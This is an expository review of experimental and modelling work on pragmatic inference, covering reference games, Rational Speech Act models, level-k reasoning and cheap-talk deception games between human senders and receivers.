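Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, gave each participant 66 trials, including 12 simple and 12 harder ones. The objects were robots and monsters wearing hats or scarves. The speaker sent a picture of a single feature, but had no picture for "robot" or "scarf". In one simple trial, the message "red hat" fitted a robot and a green monster. The speaker could have identified the monster with "green monster", but had no other way to refer to the robot, so the robot was the better guess. In a harder trial, the better guess also had a second feature the speaker could send, but the third object shared that feature.

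The 51 listeners in the analysis chose the better guess in 77 percent of the simple trials and 57 percent of the harder ones. In a corresponding task, 50 speakers chose the better message in 82 percent of the simple trials and 53 percent of the harder ones. The predictions of a standard RSA model with a small allowance for errors had a correlation of 0.997 with these averages.

The individual answers supported a different conclusion. Franke and Degen fitted a model in which each person has a level from 0 to 2 and keeps it throughout the experiment.

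| Level | Listener | Share of listeners | Speaker | Share of speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takes the message literally | 30% | Picks any true message | 12% |
| 1 | Responds to a literal speaker | 56% | Responds to a literal listener (S1) | 84% |
| 2 | Responds to S1 (L1) | 14% | Responds to a level 1 listener | 4% |

The RSA speaker therefore describes most speakers, but the RSA listener describes only about one listener in seven. The plausible range for the share of L1 listeners is wide, from 5 to 24 percent, but the data clearly rule out a majority. Franke and Degen compared their mixture with a model in which 95 percent of listeners are L1, and the listeners' answers favoured the mixture by a factor of about 36 billion. The speakers' answers slightly favoured a model in which 95 percent of speakers are S1 over the mixture, by a factor of about four.

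People were also fairly consistent within each kind of trial. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* (2026) notes that Franke and Degen's listeners either seemed to guess or chose the better object at least 75 percent of the time.

Differences in α alone can't account for what these types explain. If the objects are equally salient, an L1 listener who is right in 95 percent of the simple trials should be right in about 90 percent of the harder ones, because the same α governs both. No value of α lets the L1 model fit a person who does very well in the simple trials but guesses in the harder ones.

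It is less certain that level 1 listeners were thinking about a speaker. They could have followed the rule that "red hat" means a red hat and nothing else the speaker could have mentioned. With this rule, they would also have picked the robot in the simple trial, and it wouldn't have helped them in the harder one. Franke and Degen describe level 1 behaviour as a simple heuristic based on how informative the messages are.

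### How much salience explains

Sikos and colleagues tested whether RSA predicts listeners' answers better than a much simpler model, in which a listener considers only the objects that the word fits and chooses among them according to the prior. RSA makes the same predictions as this model in these games when α is 0. Across three experiments, 5,625 people completed one trial each.

In the first experiment, listeners' choices correlated at 0.89 with the simpler model and 0.87 with RSA. In the displays where the two models disagree, the correlations were 0.84 for the simpler model and 0.69 for RSA.

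One of these displays contained two identical blue boots and a blue mitt, and the speaker said "blue". Reasoning about the speaker favours the boots, since she could have identified the mitt by saying "mitt". But the mitt stands out, and 69 percent of people chose it when they didn't know what word the speaker had used. With this prior, the simpler model predicts that 69 percent of listeners will choose the mitt, and RSA with α at 1 predicts 58 percent. In fact, 79 percent chose it. RSA predicts the most popular choice correctly, but only because the prior outweighs the inference about the speaker.

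Sikos and colleagues also used displays like the one in the game with the blue square, such as a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot. The blue boot is the better guess for both "blue" and "boot".

| Word | Chose the blue boot, first experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 49% | 64% | 61% |
| "boot" | 46% | 45% | 37% |

Listeners made the inference more often than chance only for colour words, and only in the last two experiments. Neither model explains why the kind of word matters. Sikos and colleagues suggest that people expect a noun, so an adjective surprises them and makes them think harder. Speakers had no such difficulty. When they had to describe the blue mitt, 94 percent chose "mitt" over "blue".

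One reply is that a single online trial with an imaginary partner gives listeners little reason to think about that partner. Frank and several coauthors conceded in 2016 that such trials remove much of the context that produces pragmatic inferences. Sikos and colleagues tried to address this in their third experiment by telling participants they were helping to disarm a bomb. People rated this version as more engaging, at 88 out of 100 instead of 81, but hardly reasoned more, so boredom is an unlikely explanation. Inexperience is still possible, since everyone had only one trial. But Franke and Degen's listeners had dozens of trials and were still right only 57 percent of the time on the harder kind of inference.

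The two studies therefore agree that few listeners respond to an informative speaker. The experiments by Sikos and colleagues can't show that listeners ignore the speaker altogether, because every object had one colour word and one shape word, so level 1 listeners would have given the same answers as literal listeners. The equation for the simpler model describes a listener who responds to a speaker choosing at random among true words. For the three faces, it already gives the first face a probability of 0.67 after "mustache".

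### Right answers for other reasons

Mayn and Demberg repeated Franke and Degen's listening experiment and analysed the answers of 57 people. At the end, they showed each person one simple and one harder trial again and asked them to explain their choice. Two annotators then classified the explanations.

In the simple trials, 27.5 percent of the correct answers came with an explanation that was neither the expected reasoning nor a guess. Most of the people who gave these explanations had picked the object that looked most like the message, for example because the robot's hat faced the same way as the hat in the picture. Many of them were right in nearly all the simple trials, so their scores alone would have made them look like good reasoners.

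Mayn and Demberg tested how much the pictures mattered by running a version in which the speaker could send any feature, including "robot", so listeners who saw "red hat" no longer had a reason to prefer the robot. People who relied on resemblance or similar reasons still chose the object that had been correct in the original simple trials 89 percent of the time.

They then replaced the robots and monsters with plain coloured shapes. Only one of the 60 participants mentioned resemblance, and nearly all the others either gave the expected reasoning or said they had guessed. The gap between simple and harder trials was about the same as in Franke and Degen's data. The original pictures therefore seem to have distorted the classification of individuals more than the overall pattern.

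Mayn and Demberg acknowledge that people may make up such explanations afterwards, but the explanations matched people's choices. Of the 88 people across the four versions who explained a simple trial by what the speaker could have said instead, 78 had chosen the better object both times they saw the trial. Only 17 of the 53 people who said they had guessed had chosen it both times.

Mayn (2026) reports in *The Dynamics of Pragmatics* that performance in reference games depends on logical reasoning and theory of mind, but not on working memory. Listeners may also take an ambiguous message literally from a speaker who seems incompetent or uncooperative, but draw an inference from the same message if the speaker seems capable. They adjust quickly as they learn about a particular speaker. The shares of people Franke and Degen found at each level therefore describe how people treated an anonymous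 partner, and some listeners at levels 0 and 1 might have reasoned through more steps with a partner they trusted.

### Few rounds or a careless speaker

As in the class test example, different combinations of α and depth can give the same answer in the game with the blue square. After "blue", an L2 listener with α at 1 gives the blue square a probability of 0.64, and so does an L1 listener with α at about 1.32. The game is symmetrical, so both also give it 0.64 after "square". "Green" and "circle" each fit only one object, so both listeners choose that object. A listener's answers to the four words therefore can't separate the two explanations.

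The three faces can separate them:

| Listener | First face, after "mustache" | Second face, after "glasses" |
|---|---|---|
| L1, α = 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| L1, α = 1.81 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| L2, α = 1 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| L1, α = 4 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| L2, α = 4 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |

The L1 and L2 listeners give the same answer to "glasses" but different answers to "mustache". On hearing "mustache", L1 gives the first face a probability of 0.67 at every α, because S1 is equally likely to use either word for the second face. L2 gives the first face a higher probability, because it reasons about a speaker who knows that L1 associates "mustache" with the first face and who therefore prefers "glasses" for the second.

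An experimenter could use this by asking the same person about both words several times. Bets would work better than choices, because a listener who always picks the likelier face will choose the first one after "mustache" whether he is at L1 or L2. The experimenter would also need to measure the prior, since an eye-catching first face would raise bets on it after "mustache" without any further reasoning.

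### Estimating how far speakers reason

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, by Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas, compares depth with α in a larger set of reference games. In each of 46,994 rounds, a speaker described one of three colour patches in her own words and a listener tried to pick it out. The right description depends on the other patches. For example, a speaker might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch matches "purple" better.

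Jacob and colleagues sorted pairs of players into six groups by how often they succeeded, then estimated how many steps of reasoning the speakers in each group used. The least successful group looked entirely literal, while the more successful groups looked like mixtures of literal and pragmatic speakers. When they sorted the rounds of the game by difficulty instead, they found signs of pragmatic speakers only in the hardest rounds.

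These estimates describe groups, so they don't show how far any individual reasoned. Grouping pairs by success also partly creates the link between depth and success, because pragmatic speakers should be easier to understand, so their pairs will tend to be in the more successful groups. Varying depth did not predict much better than varying α. With the groups based on success, the model correctly identified the speaker's colour 84.0 percent of the time when depth varied between groups and 83.9 percent when α varied. A model with only a literal listener was correct 83.3 percent of the time.

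### An automated search for better models

In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) used a system called Auto-Psych to search for better models. Its language-model agents write theories as computer programs, choose displays for which the theories make different predictions, and test the theories on people online. Frank and Goodman are co-authors.

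The system started with five textbook models and 50,587 trials from earlier papers, including those by Sikos and colleagues and by Mayn and Demberg. It first searched these data, then ran nine new experiments with 1,659 people, in three separate runs. Prystawski and colleagues then compared the best model from each run with the best of its starting models, using 14,404 new trials from 1,108 people. Two of the three new models predicted the answers significantly better.

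The best model describes an L2 listener, one round beyond the standard RSA listener. The listener's prior favours objects with more features. If a word fits three or four objects, the listener also prefers the one with the fewest or the most features to those in between. The model has 17 parameters, while the starting models for the new experiments had at most seven. When Prystawski and colleagues removed its parts one at a time, removing the first five made almost no difference. Further cuts soon made the predictions worse, and the simplified model still had more parameters than any of the starting models.

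This listener reasons further than almost all of Franke and Degen's participants seemed to. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a single model of everyone's answers can predict them well without describing any individual, as the original RSA model did. The extra round of reasoning may also have the same effect as a higher α. The search therefore predicts people's choices better, but it is weak evidence that they imagine a speaker who imagines a pragmatic listener.

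## What the speech act model predicts beyond reference games

In a reference game, the speaker knows which object she means, wants only to identify it, and uses words that are either true or false of it. Most conversation doesn't meet all of these assumptions, so researchers have extended the basic RSA model by relaxing them one at a time. The extended models often fit people's answers well. But if a model fits because of its new assumption, the fit is only weak evidence that listeners reason about speakers who reason about listeners.

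### Speakers who have seen only part of the evidence

If a speaker has looked at all three apples in a bowl and says "some of the apples are red", she probably means that not all of them are. If she has looked at only two, she may just not know the color of the third. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, built this difference into the model by letting the speaker be unsure of the facts. She averages the usefulness of each statement over the possibilities she can't rule out, and never says anything that might be false. The listener knows how many apples she looked at, but not what she saw.

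Suppose each apple has a 62 percent chance of being red and α is 3.4, the values that fitted best in their experiments. Before the speaker says anything, the chance that all three apples are red is 0.24. After she says "some", it changes as follows:

| Apples she looked at | Probability that all three are red |
|---|---|
| Three | 0.01 |
| Two | 0.28 |
| One | 0.38 |

A speaker who had looked at only one or two apples couldn't safely say "all", so the listener learns only that she saw at least one red one.

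Fifty people read stories of this kind. In one, Laura gets three letters that almost always contain checks, and says on the phone that she has looked at two and that some of the letters have checks inside. Participants divided $100 among the possible numbers of checks. They bet much less on three than on two when the speaker had looked at all three objects, but the two bets did not differ significantly when the speaker had looked at only one or two. This analysis left out people who doubted the story, for example because they thought Laura might know about the third letter anyway.

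Number words allow a finer test if "one" literally means "at least one". Suppose Laura has looked at two of three letters and says that one has a check inside. She would probably have said "two" if she had seen two checks, so a total of three is unlikely. But the third letter might contain a check, so the total could be one or two. As predicted, another 50 people bet more on one than on three, but not significantly more on one than on two. Across both experiments, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the average bets. The correlation was 0.95 when the excluded trials were put back and the model used each person's own beliefs about the objects and the speaker's knowledge.

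Goodman and Stuhlmüller take the model's fit as support for limited recursion, but they tested only one depth, and even less recursion produces most of the pattern. A listener who imagines a literal speaker, choosing at random among the statements she knows to be true, gives the same answers to "some" as the RSA listener when she has looked at one or two apples. When she has looked at all three, he also lowers the probability that "all" is true, to 0.14. The component the model adds, the speaker's knowledge, explains why the inference weakens when she has seen fewer apples. The result for number words also depends on a disputed assumption. *Logic and felicity in the face of intellectual disability* notes that theorists disagree about whether "two" means "at least two" or "exactly two", and that people under mental load often choose the exact meaning.

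### Exaggeration

In the basic model, the speaker never says anything she knows to be false, so the listener has to believe a friend who says her new kettle cost $10,000. In *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014) let the speaker convey how she feels about the price instead of the price itself, and had the listener infer which she wants to convey.

In a simplified version, a kettle costs either $50, with a probability of 0.99, or $10,000. Buyers are annoyed by the price 20 percent of the time if they paid $50 and always if they paid $10,000. L0 takes the stated price literally, so he is certain that the speaker is annoyed if she says "$10,000" and thinks there is a 20 percent chance of it if she says "$50". An annoyed speaker who wants only to convey her annoyance therefore says "$10,000" 83 percent of the time (with α = 1), whatever she paid. If L1 thinks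 that speakers are equally likely to want to convey the price or the feeling and he hears "$10,000", he concludes that the speaker is certainly annoyed and that there is a 90 percent chance she paid $50.

Kao and colleagues also let speakers round their numbers, and assumed that sharp numbers such as 1,001 take more effort to say than round ones. This explains why people take "$1,000" as approximate and "$1,001" as exact. They asked one group how likely various prices were for kettles, watches and laptops, and another how likely a buyer was to find each price too high. The model's predictions correlated at 0.968 with 120 other people's judgements of what a buyer had really paid. They correlated at 0.775 with a further 160 people's judgements of whether the buyer found the item too expensive, but these ratings were noisy. The average ratings of two random halves of the group correlated at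 only 0.833.

Without the alternative goals, the model interpreted "$1,000" for a kettle literally, so its success depends on them. The recursion also contributes, because the speaker exaggerates to affect a listener. But every version that Kao and colleagues compared had the same recursion, so the comparison doesn't test its contribution. A listener who had only learned that people state absurd prices when they are annoyed might give much the same answers.

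### Redundant descriptions

People often say more than they need to. If a small blue pin, a big blue pin and a big red pin are on a table, "the small pin" identifies the first, but speakers frequently say "the small blue pin". They are much less likely to call the red one "the big red pin". If words are strictly true or false of an object, "small" and "small blue" are equally informative, and any penalty for the extra word favours the shorter description.

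Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *When redundancy is useful*, instead let words fit objects to a degree. Suppose a size word has a value of 0.8 for objects it fits and 0.2 for the others, while a colour word has values of 0.99 and 0.01. The value of a two-word description for an object is the product of the two words' values for that object.

| Object meant | Description | Probability that L0 picks it |
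|---|---|---|
| Small blue pin | "small" | 0.67 |
| Small blue pin | "small blue" | 0.80 |
| Big red pin | "red" | 0.980 |
| Big red pin | "big red" | 0.988 |

The colour word helps because "small" is unreliable, whereas "red" hardly needs help. With α at 23 and a cost of 0.12 for the second word, the speaker adds the redundant colour 80 percent of the time and the redundant size 7 percent of the time. In an earlier experiment that Degen and colleagues cite, the rates were 79 and 7 percent. Two adjustable numbers can easily match two results, so this agreement means little by itself. (Anyone reproducing their own illustration should know that its figures, 0.48 for "small" and 0.50 for "small blue", come from exponentiating the word values, which their equation doesn't do. With the equation as printed, no costs and their α of 30, the speaker would add the redundant size more than half the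 time.)

The better test is whether the same assumption explains other patterns. Suppose the small blue pin is on a table with four big pins. "Small" gives it a probability of 0.50. Adding "blue" raises this to 0.57 if one of the big pins is red and the others are blue, but to 0.80 if three are red. The model therefore predicts that speakers will mention redundant colours more often in varied scenes. Ruud Koolen and his coauthors compared scenes that varied little with scenes that varied more, and the share of descriptions with a redundant colour rose from 4 to 24 percent in one experiment and from 9 to 18 percent in another. Degen and colleagues found the same tendencies in an online game with 58 pairs of people. Their account also explains why speakers almost always mention the colour of a blue banana, even with no other banana in sight, but not that of a yellow one. If "banana" fits a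 blue banana poorly, the colour word is useful.

All of this comes from the unreliable words. The model has a single step, from L0 to S1. As in the original reference games, a speaker could make the same choices without imagining a listener. *Modeling cross-linguistic production of referring expressions* (Waldon and Degen, 2021) combined unreliable words with a speaker who plans her description one word at a time, and this version also produces more redundant colour words than redundant size words.

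### Uncertain word meanings

"Anna got the car to start" suggests that she had some trouble with it, while "Anna started the car" doesn't. The basic model can't explain this difference if the sentences have the same literal meaning. L0 interprets both in the same way, so S1 uses the longer one equally rarely for easy and difficult starts. L1 therefore learns nothing about the difficulty from the choice of sentence, and neither do the listeners in later rounds.

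Bergen and colleagues solve this by making the listener unsure what the sentences literally mean. Each might cover both kinds of start, only easy ones or only difficult ones. S1 has one of these meanings in mind for each sentence and expects L0 to share it, while L1 considers every combination. Suppose all nine combinations are equally likely, a third of starts are difficult, the longer sentence costs 0.5 more and α is 4. L0 takes the prior into account here, and a speaker with no true sentence available stays silent. The probability of a difficult start, after the longer sentence, is then:

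| Listener | Basic model | Uncertain meanings |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| L2 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| L3 | 0.33 | 0.93 |

L0 favors an easy start when it interprets the shorter sentence, unless the sentence's meaning rules that out. A speaker who means a difficult start therefore has more reason to accept the extra effort of the longer sentence. As a result, L1 only slightly prefers to interpret the longer sentence as a difficult start, but later rounds strengthen this preference.

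The added component and the recursion both matter in this example, and a single round achieves very little at these settings. That makes it a better argument for deep reasoning than the other three, at least in principle. But the example shows what the model can derive, and people don't need to carry out three rounds in conversation to know what "got the car to start" suggests, since they could have learned it as a convention.

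The same approach helps explain "some or all of the students passed", which is literally equivalent to "some of the students passed" but doesn't suggest that anyone failed. If "some" might mean "some but not all", the shorter sentence might exclude the case where everyone passed. Adding "or all" includes that case whatever "some" means. This explanation requires uncertainty about the meanings of individual words, since the listener needs to know how the meaning of "some" affects the longer phrase.

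In 2020, Michael Franke and Leon Bergen tested rational speech act models on sentences with two quantifiers, such as "All of the aliens drank some of their water". This can mean that every alien drank at least some, that every alien drank some but not all, or that every alien drank some and at least one didn't finish. Franke and Bergen compared the basic model with one in which word meanings are uncertain, one in which the speaker chooses which sense of "some" she intends, and one in which she chooses among all the readings that grammar might supply for the whole sentence. The data clearly favoured the last model.

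This is a limited success for RSA. The listener in the model reasons about which reading a speaker intends, but the "not all" readings come from the grammar, whereas in the basic model they come from the reasoning. All four models contain a speaker who reasons about a listener, so comparing them shows which extra component they need but does not test the recursion.

### When prior beliefs are strong

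If someone throws several marbles into a pool and reports that "some of the marbles sank", most listeners conclude that some didn't, even though marbles normally sink. The basic model predicts that listeners will still think all of them probably sank. Suppose a listener is initially 99 percent sure that all the marbles would sink, and the speaker can say "some" or "all". With α at 4 and an L0 that ignores the prior, L1 gives "all of them sank" a probability of 0.85 after hearing "some". With α at 1, the probability is 0.97.

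Scontras and colleagues point out that such a listener has still drawn the inference, because he now considers "all" less probable than before. A listener can count "not all" as part of what the speaker conveyed and remain fairly sure that it is false. But this doesn't rescue the prediction, because experimenters ask people what they believe after hearing the sentence. In *Wonky Worlds* (2015), Judith Degen, Michael Henry Tessler and Noah Goodman measured people's expectations about many such events and then their interpretations of "some". The basic model greatly overestimated how much the expectations affected the interpretations.

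They remedied this by letting the listener doubt whether his usual expectations apply. The marbles might be hollow, for example, or the pool might be full of something other than water. In a simplified version, the listener starts with a probability of 0.10 that the situation is abnormal, in which case he considers "all" and "not all" equally likely. With α at 4, after hearing "some" he now gives "all of them sank" a probability of 0.48 instead of 0.85. If he starts with a probability of 0.50 that the situation is abnormal, his probability that all of them sank falls to 0.15. The extended model fitted people's interpretations much better. It also predicted the general pattern in separate judgements of how normal the situation seemed after each statement.

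Carcassi and Szymanik (2022) argue in *Heavy Tails and the Shape of Modified Numerals* that prior beliefs strongly affect what listeners take "more than 100" to convey. But the basic model gives the prior the same weight in every case, even when an odd remark should make a listener reconsider it.

A strong prior can also reverse an inference. "Mary came" often suggests that only Mary came. Suppose the listener knows that Mary came and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Peter came too. The speaker can say "Mary came" at no cost, or "only Mary came" or "Mary and Peter came" at a cost of 1. If L0 shares the listener's prior, it interprets "Mary came" as probably meaning that both came. A speaker who means both can therefore use the shorter sentence, while one who means Mary alone has more reason to add "only". L1 therefore raises the probability that Peter came from 0.80 to 0.89 with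 α at 1, and to 0.98 with α at 4.

Alexandre Cremers, Ethan Wilcox and Benjamin Spector showed in 2023 that many RSA models make this prediction, but they didn't find the effect in their experiment. Speakers did take prior beliefs into account when choosing what to say, as RSA predicts. But the models that best fit the data overall included a separate grammatical mechanism that can add "only" to a sentence's meaning regardless of what the listener believes.

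In the example, the unwanted prediction disappears if L0 ignores the prior. The speaker then says "Mary came" equally often in both cases, so L1 learns nothing from her choice and his probability stays at 0.80. This means he also fails to draw the usual inference that only Mary came. Here the recursion produces the wrong inference or none, and the grammatical component has to supply the right one.

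### Can the framework explain any result?

Modellers added a variable for odd situations when the basic model failed on the marbles example, and Kao and colleagues added the speaker's goals when it failed on exaggeration. Scontras and colleagues list other things that models have treated as uncertain, including the standard for words like "tall", the question the speaker is answering, and whether she wants to be polite. Modellers can also choose the alternatives, the costs, the prior and α. With so many adjustable parts, a critic can reasonably ask what result would count against the framework.

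Degen describes RSA as both "a theory undergoing constant incremental revision" and a tool for stating rival hypotheses precisely. A tool doesn't need to be refutable. The charge of being irrefutable is more serious for particular models, and the usual reply is that researchers can measure many of the added quantities separately and compare the models on new data. Kao and colleagues measured beliefs about prices in people who never saw the exaggerated statements. *Wonky Worlds* tested its new variable on a second prediction, people's judgements of normality.

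Model comparison can also penalise flexibility. Franke and Bergen used a Bayesian method, which averages how well a model predicts the data over all the parameter values it allowed beforehand. Suppose one model predicts that 80 percent of people will choose a certain reading, while under another every percentage is equally likely. If eight people out of ten choose that reading, the result has a probability of 0.30 under the first model and only 0.09 under the second. The flexible model does better only if the precise one is badly wrong. If three out of ten choose it, the probability is below 0.001 under the first model and still 0.09 under the second.

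Researchers have rejected several RSA models, including the basic model for the marbles and the versions that reverse the meaning of "Mary came", which is good evidence against the claim that RSA models can't fail. These results give weaker support to the framework's central idea, that speakers and listeners reason about each other. Most of the comparisons are between recursive models, so the best-fitting model is recursive whatever the data. To test the central idea, researchers would have to include models that have the same added component but no speaker who reasons about a listener, such as one whose listener imagines a literal speaker.

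### Joining comprehension and production

*A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) extends the speech act model to represent the conversational partner in more detail. It starts from an apparent paradox. People rely less on the exact words of someone who seems less competent in the language, such as a speaker with a strong foreign accent, yet they put more effort into their own words when talking to that person, using fuller descriptions and clearer pronunciation.

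Both adjustments follow if people assume that the partner's words don't reliably match the intended meaning. Suppose a listener hears "the mother gave the candle the daughter". Literally, the candle receives the daughter, but the speaker may have meant "to the daughter" and dropped the "to". In one of Wu and Cai's illustrations, the words favour the literal reading by about 70 to 1 if the partner is reliable, and by about 4 to 1 if not. If the sensible reading was ten times as likely to begin with, the listener should favour the literal reading by 7 to 1 with the reliable partner, but the sensible reading by 2.5 to 1 with the unreliable one. A speaker who expects the same partner to misunderstand her has a reason to add detail.

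The model describes a partner by who they are, how reliably they match words to meanings, and how much they know. Who they are affects what they are likely to mean and how they phrase it. For production, Wu and Cai use the RSA speaker but replace the literal listener with one who may misunderstand. For comprehension, they use a listener who corrects for errors.

This accounts for both speaking and listening with less recursion than standard RSA. The speaker thinks about how her partner will interpret her words, but the listener thinks only about what his partner is likely to mean and how accurately she will express it. He doesn't consider what else she could have said, so the equations alone don't predict that he will infer "not all" from "some". Wu and Cai cite evidence that listeners do consider a speaker's reasoning. In a reference game by Mayn and coauthors (2025), adults drew weaker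 inferences from what the speaker hadn't said when the message supposedly came from a four-year-old than when it came from an adult.

Wu and Cai ran no new experiment, and the charge of flexibility applies to their model too. They add another parameter for how much weight a person gives to the partner, and acknowledge that its effect can't be told apart from that of reliability when there is only one partner. But some of their predictions are specific enough that an experiment could prove them wrong. They predict that people who learn to distrust a particular speaker's wording will afterwards explain things more fully to that speaker. They also predict that as a partner seems less reliable, speakers will first add more detail and then less, because extra words eventually stop being worth the effort.

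## Messages when the sender may gain from misleading

A listener may distrust a speaker because she makes mistakes, or because she would gain if he believed something false. A stock analyst has a reason to praise a company's shares if her bank wants the company's business, and investors know this. Economists call her recommendation cheap talk, meaning a message that costs nothing to send and binds no one.

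### What equilibrium predicts

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out the equilibria in 1982 for games in which a sender who knows the state of the world sends a message to a receiver who doesn't, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, tested a version in which the state S is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The receiver earns most if his action equals S, while the sender earns most if it equals S + b. Both players know b, which is 0, 1 or 2. Each gets 110 points for their ideal action, 90 if the action is one step away, 57 if two steps away, and so on.

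The further apart the players' interests are, the less the sender can convey in equilibrium. If b is 0, she can report the state and the receiver can believe her. If b is 1, she can convey at most whether the state is 1 or something higher. A sender who sees 1 wants the receiver to choose 2. If she admits the state is 1, he chooses 1, and if she claims it is higher, he chooses 3 or 4, which is no closer to 2. If b is 2, a sender who sees 1 wants him to choose 3, so she would always claim the state is higher. The receiver then learns nothing from her message and chooses 3.

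The receiver would learn just as much if the sender said "4" for state 1 and "5" for every other state. Crawford and colleagues point out that literal meaning plays no role in equilibrium, because messages don't affect payoffs directly. When one player's gain is the other's loss, the receiver should ignore messages. Yet people in real conflicts do lie to their opponents, and sometimes deceive them.

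### How a lie can succeed

Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies pretended that they would attack Calais. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, starts from this example. *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* gives the Allies the following payoffs, and the Germans the opposite:

| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | −1 | 2 |
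| Allies attack Normandy | 1 | −1 |

An undefended Calais is worth more to the Allies than an undefended Normandy because it is closer to England. In equilibrium, the Allies attack Calais 40 percent of the time, the Germans defend it 60 percent of the time, and the Allies' average payoff is 0.2, whatever the Allies say beforehand.

In Crawford's level-k model, level 0 senders tell the truth and level 0 receivers believe what they hear. A level 1 sender expects the receiver to believe her, so she says "Normandy" and attacks Calais. A level 1 receiver expects this lie and prepares for the opposite of whatever he hears. A level 2 sender expects this reversal, so she says "Calais" and attacks there. A level 2 receiver expects her to be honest, so he believes the message he hears. The level 1 sender's lie therefore deceives receivers at levels 0 and 2, while the level 2 sender misleads a level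 1 receiver by telling the truth.

Crawford also allows for sophisticated players, who know how common each type is and play an equilibrium strategy given that mixture. Suppose 40 percent of possible Allied commanders are at level 1, 40 percent are at level 2 and 20 percent are sophisticated. Suppose also that 40 percent of possible German commanders believe messages, 20 percent assume the opposite and 40 percent are sophisticated.

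The level 1 and level 2 Allies attack Calais, whatever they say. A sophisticated German therefore defends Calais after either message. If he hears "Calais", there is a two-thirds chance that the sender is at level 2 and will attack there. A sophisticated Allied commander foresees this, so she says "Calais" and attacks Normandy. She beats both the Germans who believe her and the sophisticated ones, and earns 0.6 on average. If she said "Normandy" and attacked Calais, she would earn 0.2.

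The sophisticated German loses to a feint even though he made the better bet. The abstract of Crawford's paper describes cases in which rational players exploit boundedly rational ones "but are not themselves fooled". Here that is true only of the German's beliefs, since he knows that a third of "Calais" messages are feints. The feint works only while sophisticated Allies are fairly rare, because he would defend Normandy if they sent more than 60 percent of the "Calais" messages.

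This would explain why the Allies feinted towards the more valuable target. But the explanation depends on the assumed shares of each type, which a single historical event can't test.

### Exaggeration in the game with five states

The same steps produce exaggeration in the game that Wang and colleagues studied. They give a receiver the same number as the sender he responds to. With b at 1, the types behave as follows:

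| Type | Sender's message in states 1 to 5 | Receiver's action after messages 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Level 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Level 2 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 4 |
| Equilibrium | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |

A level 1 sender adds b to the state, because she expects the receiver to do what she says. A level 1 receiver subtracts 1 from messages 2 to 4. A message of 5 could come from state 4 or state 5, so he chooses 4. A level 2 sender expects this discount and adds 2 instead of 1. One more step leads to the equilibrium, so the levels don't cycle as they do in the D-Day game.

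These lies still carry information. When b is 2, a level 1 sender says 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 in the five states. Her message is false in every state except 5, but a receiver who knows her rule can identify states 1 and 2. The correlation between state and message is 0.88 for level 1 senders and 0.71 for level 2 senders, whereas in equilibrium messages would carry no information.

### Do people reveal too much?

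Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, found that senders' messages were more informative, and receivers relied on them more, than in the most informative equilibrium. They called this overcommunication and considered level-k types and quantal response equilibrium as explanations.

In the main experiment by Wang and colleagues, 36 students at Caltech played 45 rounds in changing pairs. A camera tracked the eyes of two senders in each group of six. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated the game without eye-tracking. Their 59 senders and 59 receivers in Taiwan played 20 rounds.

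| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation between state and action** | | | |
| Equilibrium | 1.00 | 0.65 or 0.71 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Hsieh and Wang | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| **Receiver's average payoff** | | | |
| Equilibrium | 110 | 91.4 | 80.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | 101.3 | 86.9 | 80.6 |
| Hsieh and Wang | 109.1 | 88.7 | 78.3 |

(Hsieh and Wang correct the equilibrium figure of 0.65 to 0.71. Both can be right. The correlation is 0.65 if receivers who learn that the state is above 1 split evenly between actions 3 and 4, and 0.71 if they all choose the same one.)

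As theory predicts, communication got worse as b rose. Receivers' actions followed the state more closely than in equilibrium only when b was 2. When b was 1, they followed it less closely. Even with b at 2, the messages contained useful information, but receivers earned no more than they would have by ignoring every message and choosing 3.

Wang and colleagues classified senders by their messages, adding a sophisticated type who responds best to what receivers actually do. Of 17 senders in the main experiment, one was at level 0, four were at level 1, three were at level 2, four were sophisticated, four followed equilibrium and one fitted no type. In an earlier experiment, which kept the same 12 pairs throughout, a third of the senders were at level 0, perhaps because honesty earns more with a regular partner. Across the two experiments, 18 percent of senders were at level 0, 25 percent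 were at level 1, 25 percent were at level 2, 14 percent were sophisticated and 18 percent followed equilibrium.

Hsieh and Wang put 14 percent of their senders at level 0, 39 percent at level 1 and 47 percent at level 2. They left out the higher types, which 20 rounds could hardly distinguish from level 2. When the same people then played a version with three states, the share at level 2 rose to 63 percent. Hsieh and Wang suggest that senders expect more sophisticated receivers in a simpler game. But the simpler game always came second, so practice could also explain the rise. Level 2 is also the same as equilibrium when there are three states and b is 1.

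### What eyes and pupils add

Usable eye-tracking recordings from ten senders show which payoffs they considered. They looked at the payoffs for the true state about five times as long as at those for each other state. A sender who took the receiver's point of view would consider all five states, since the receiver doesn't know which is true. The senders also looked at their own payoffs nearly 50 percent longer than at the receiver's.

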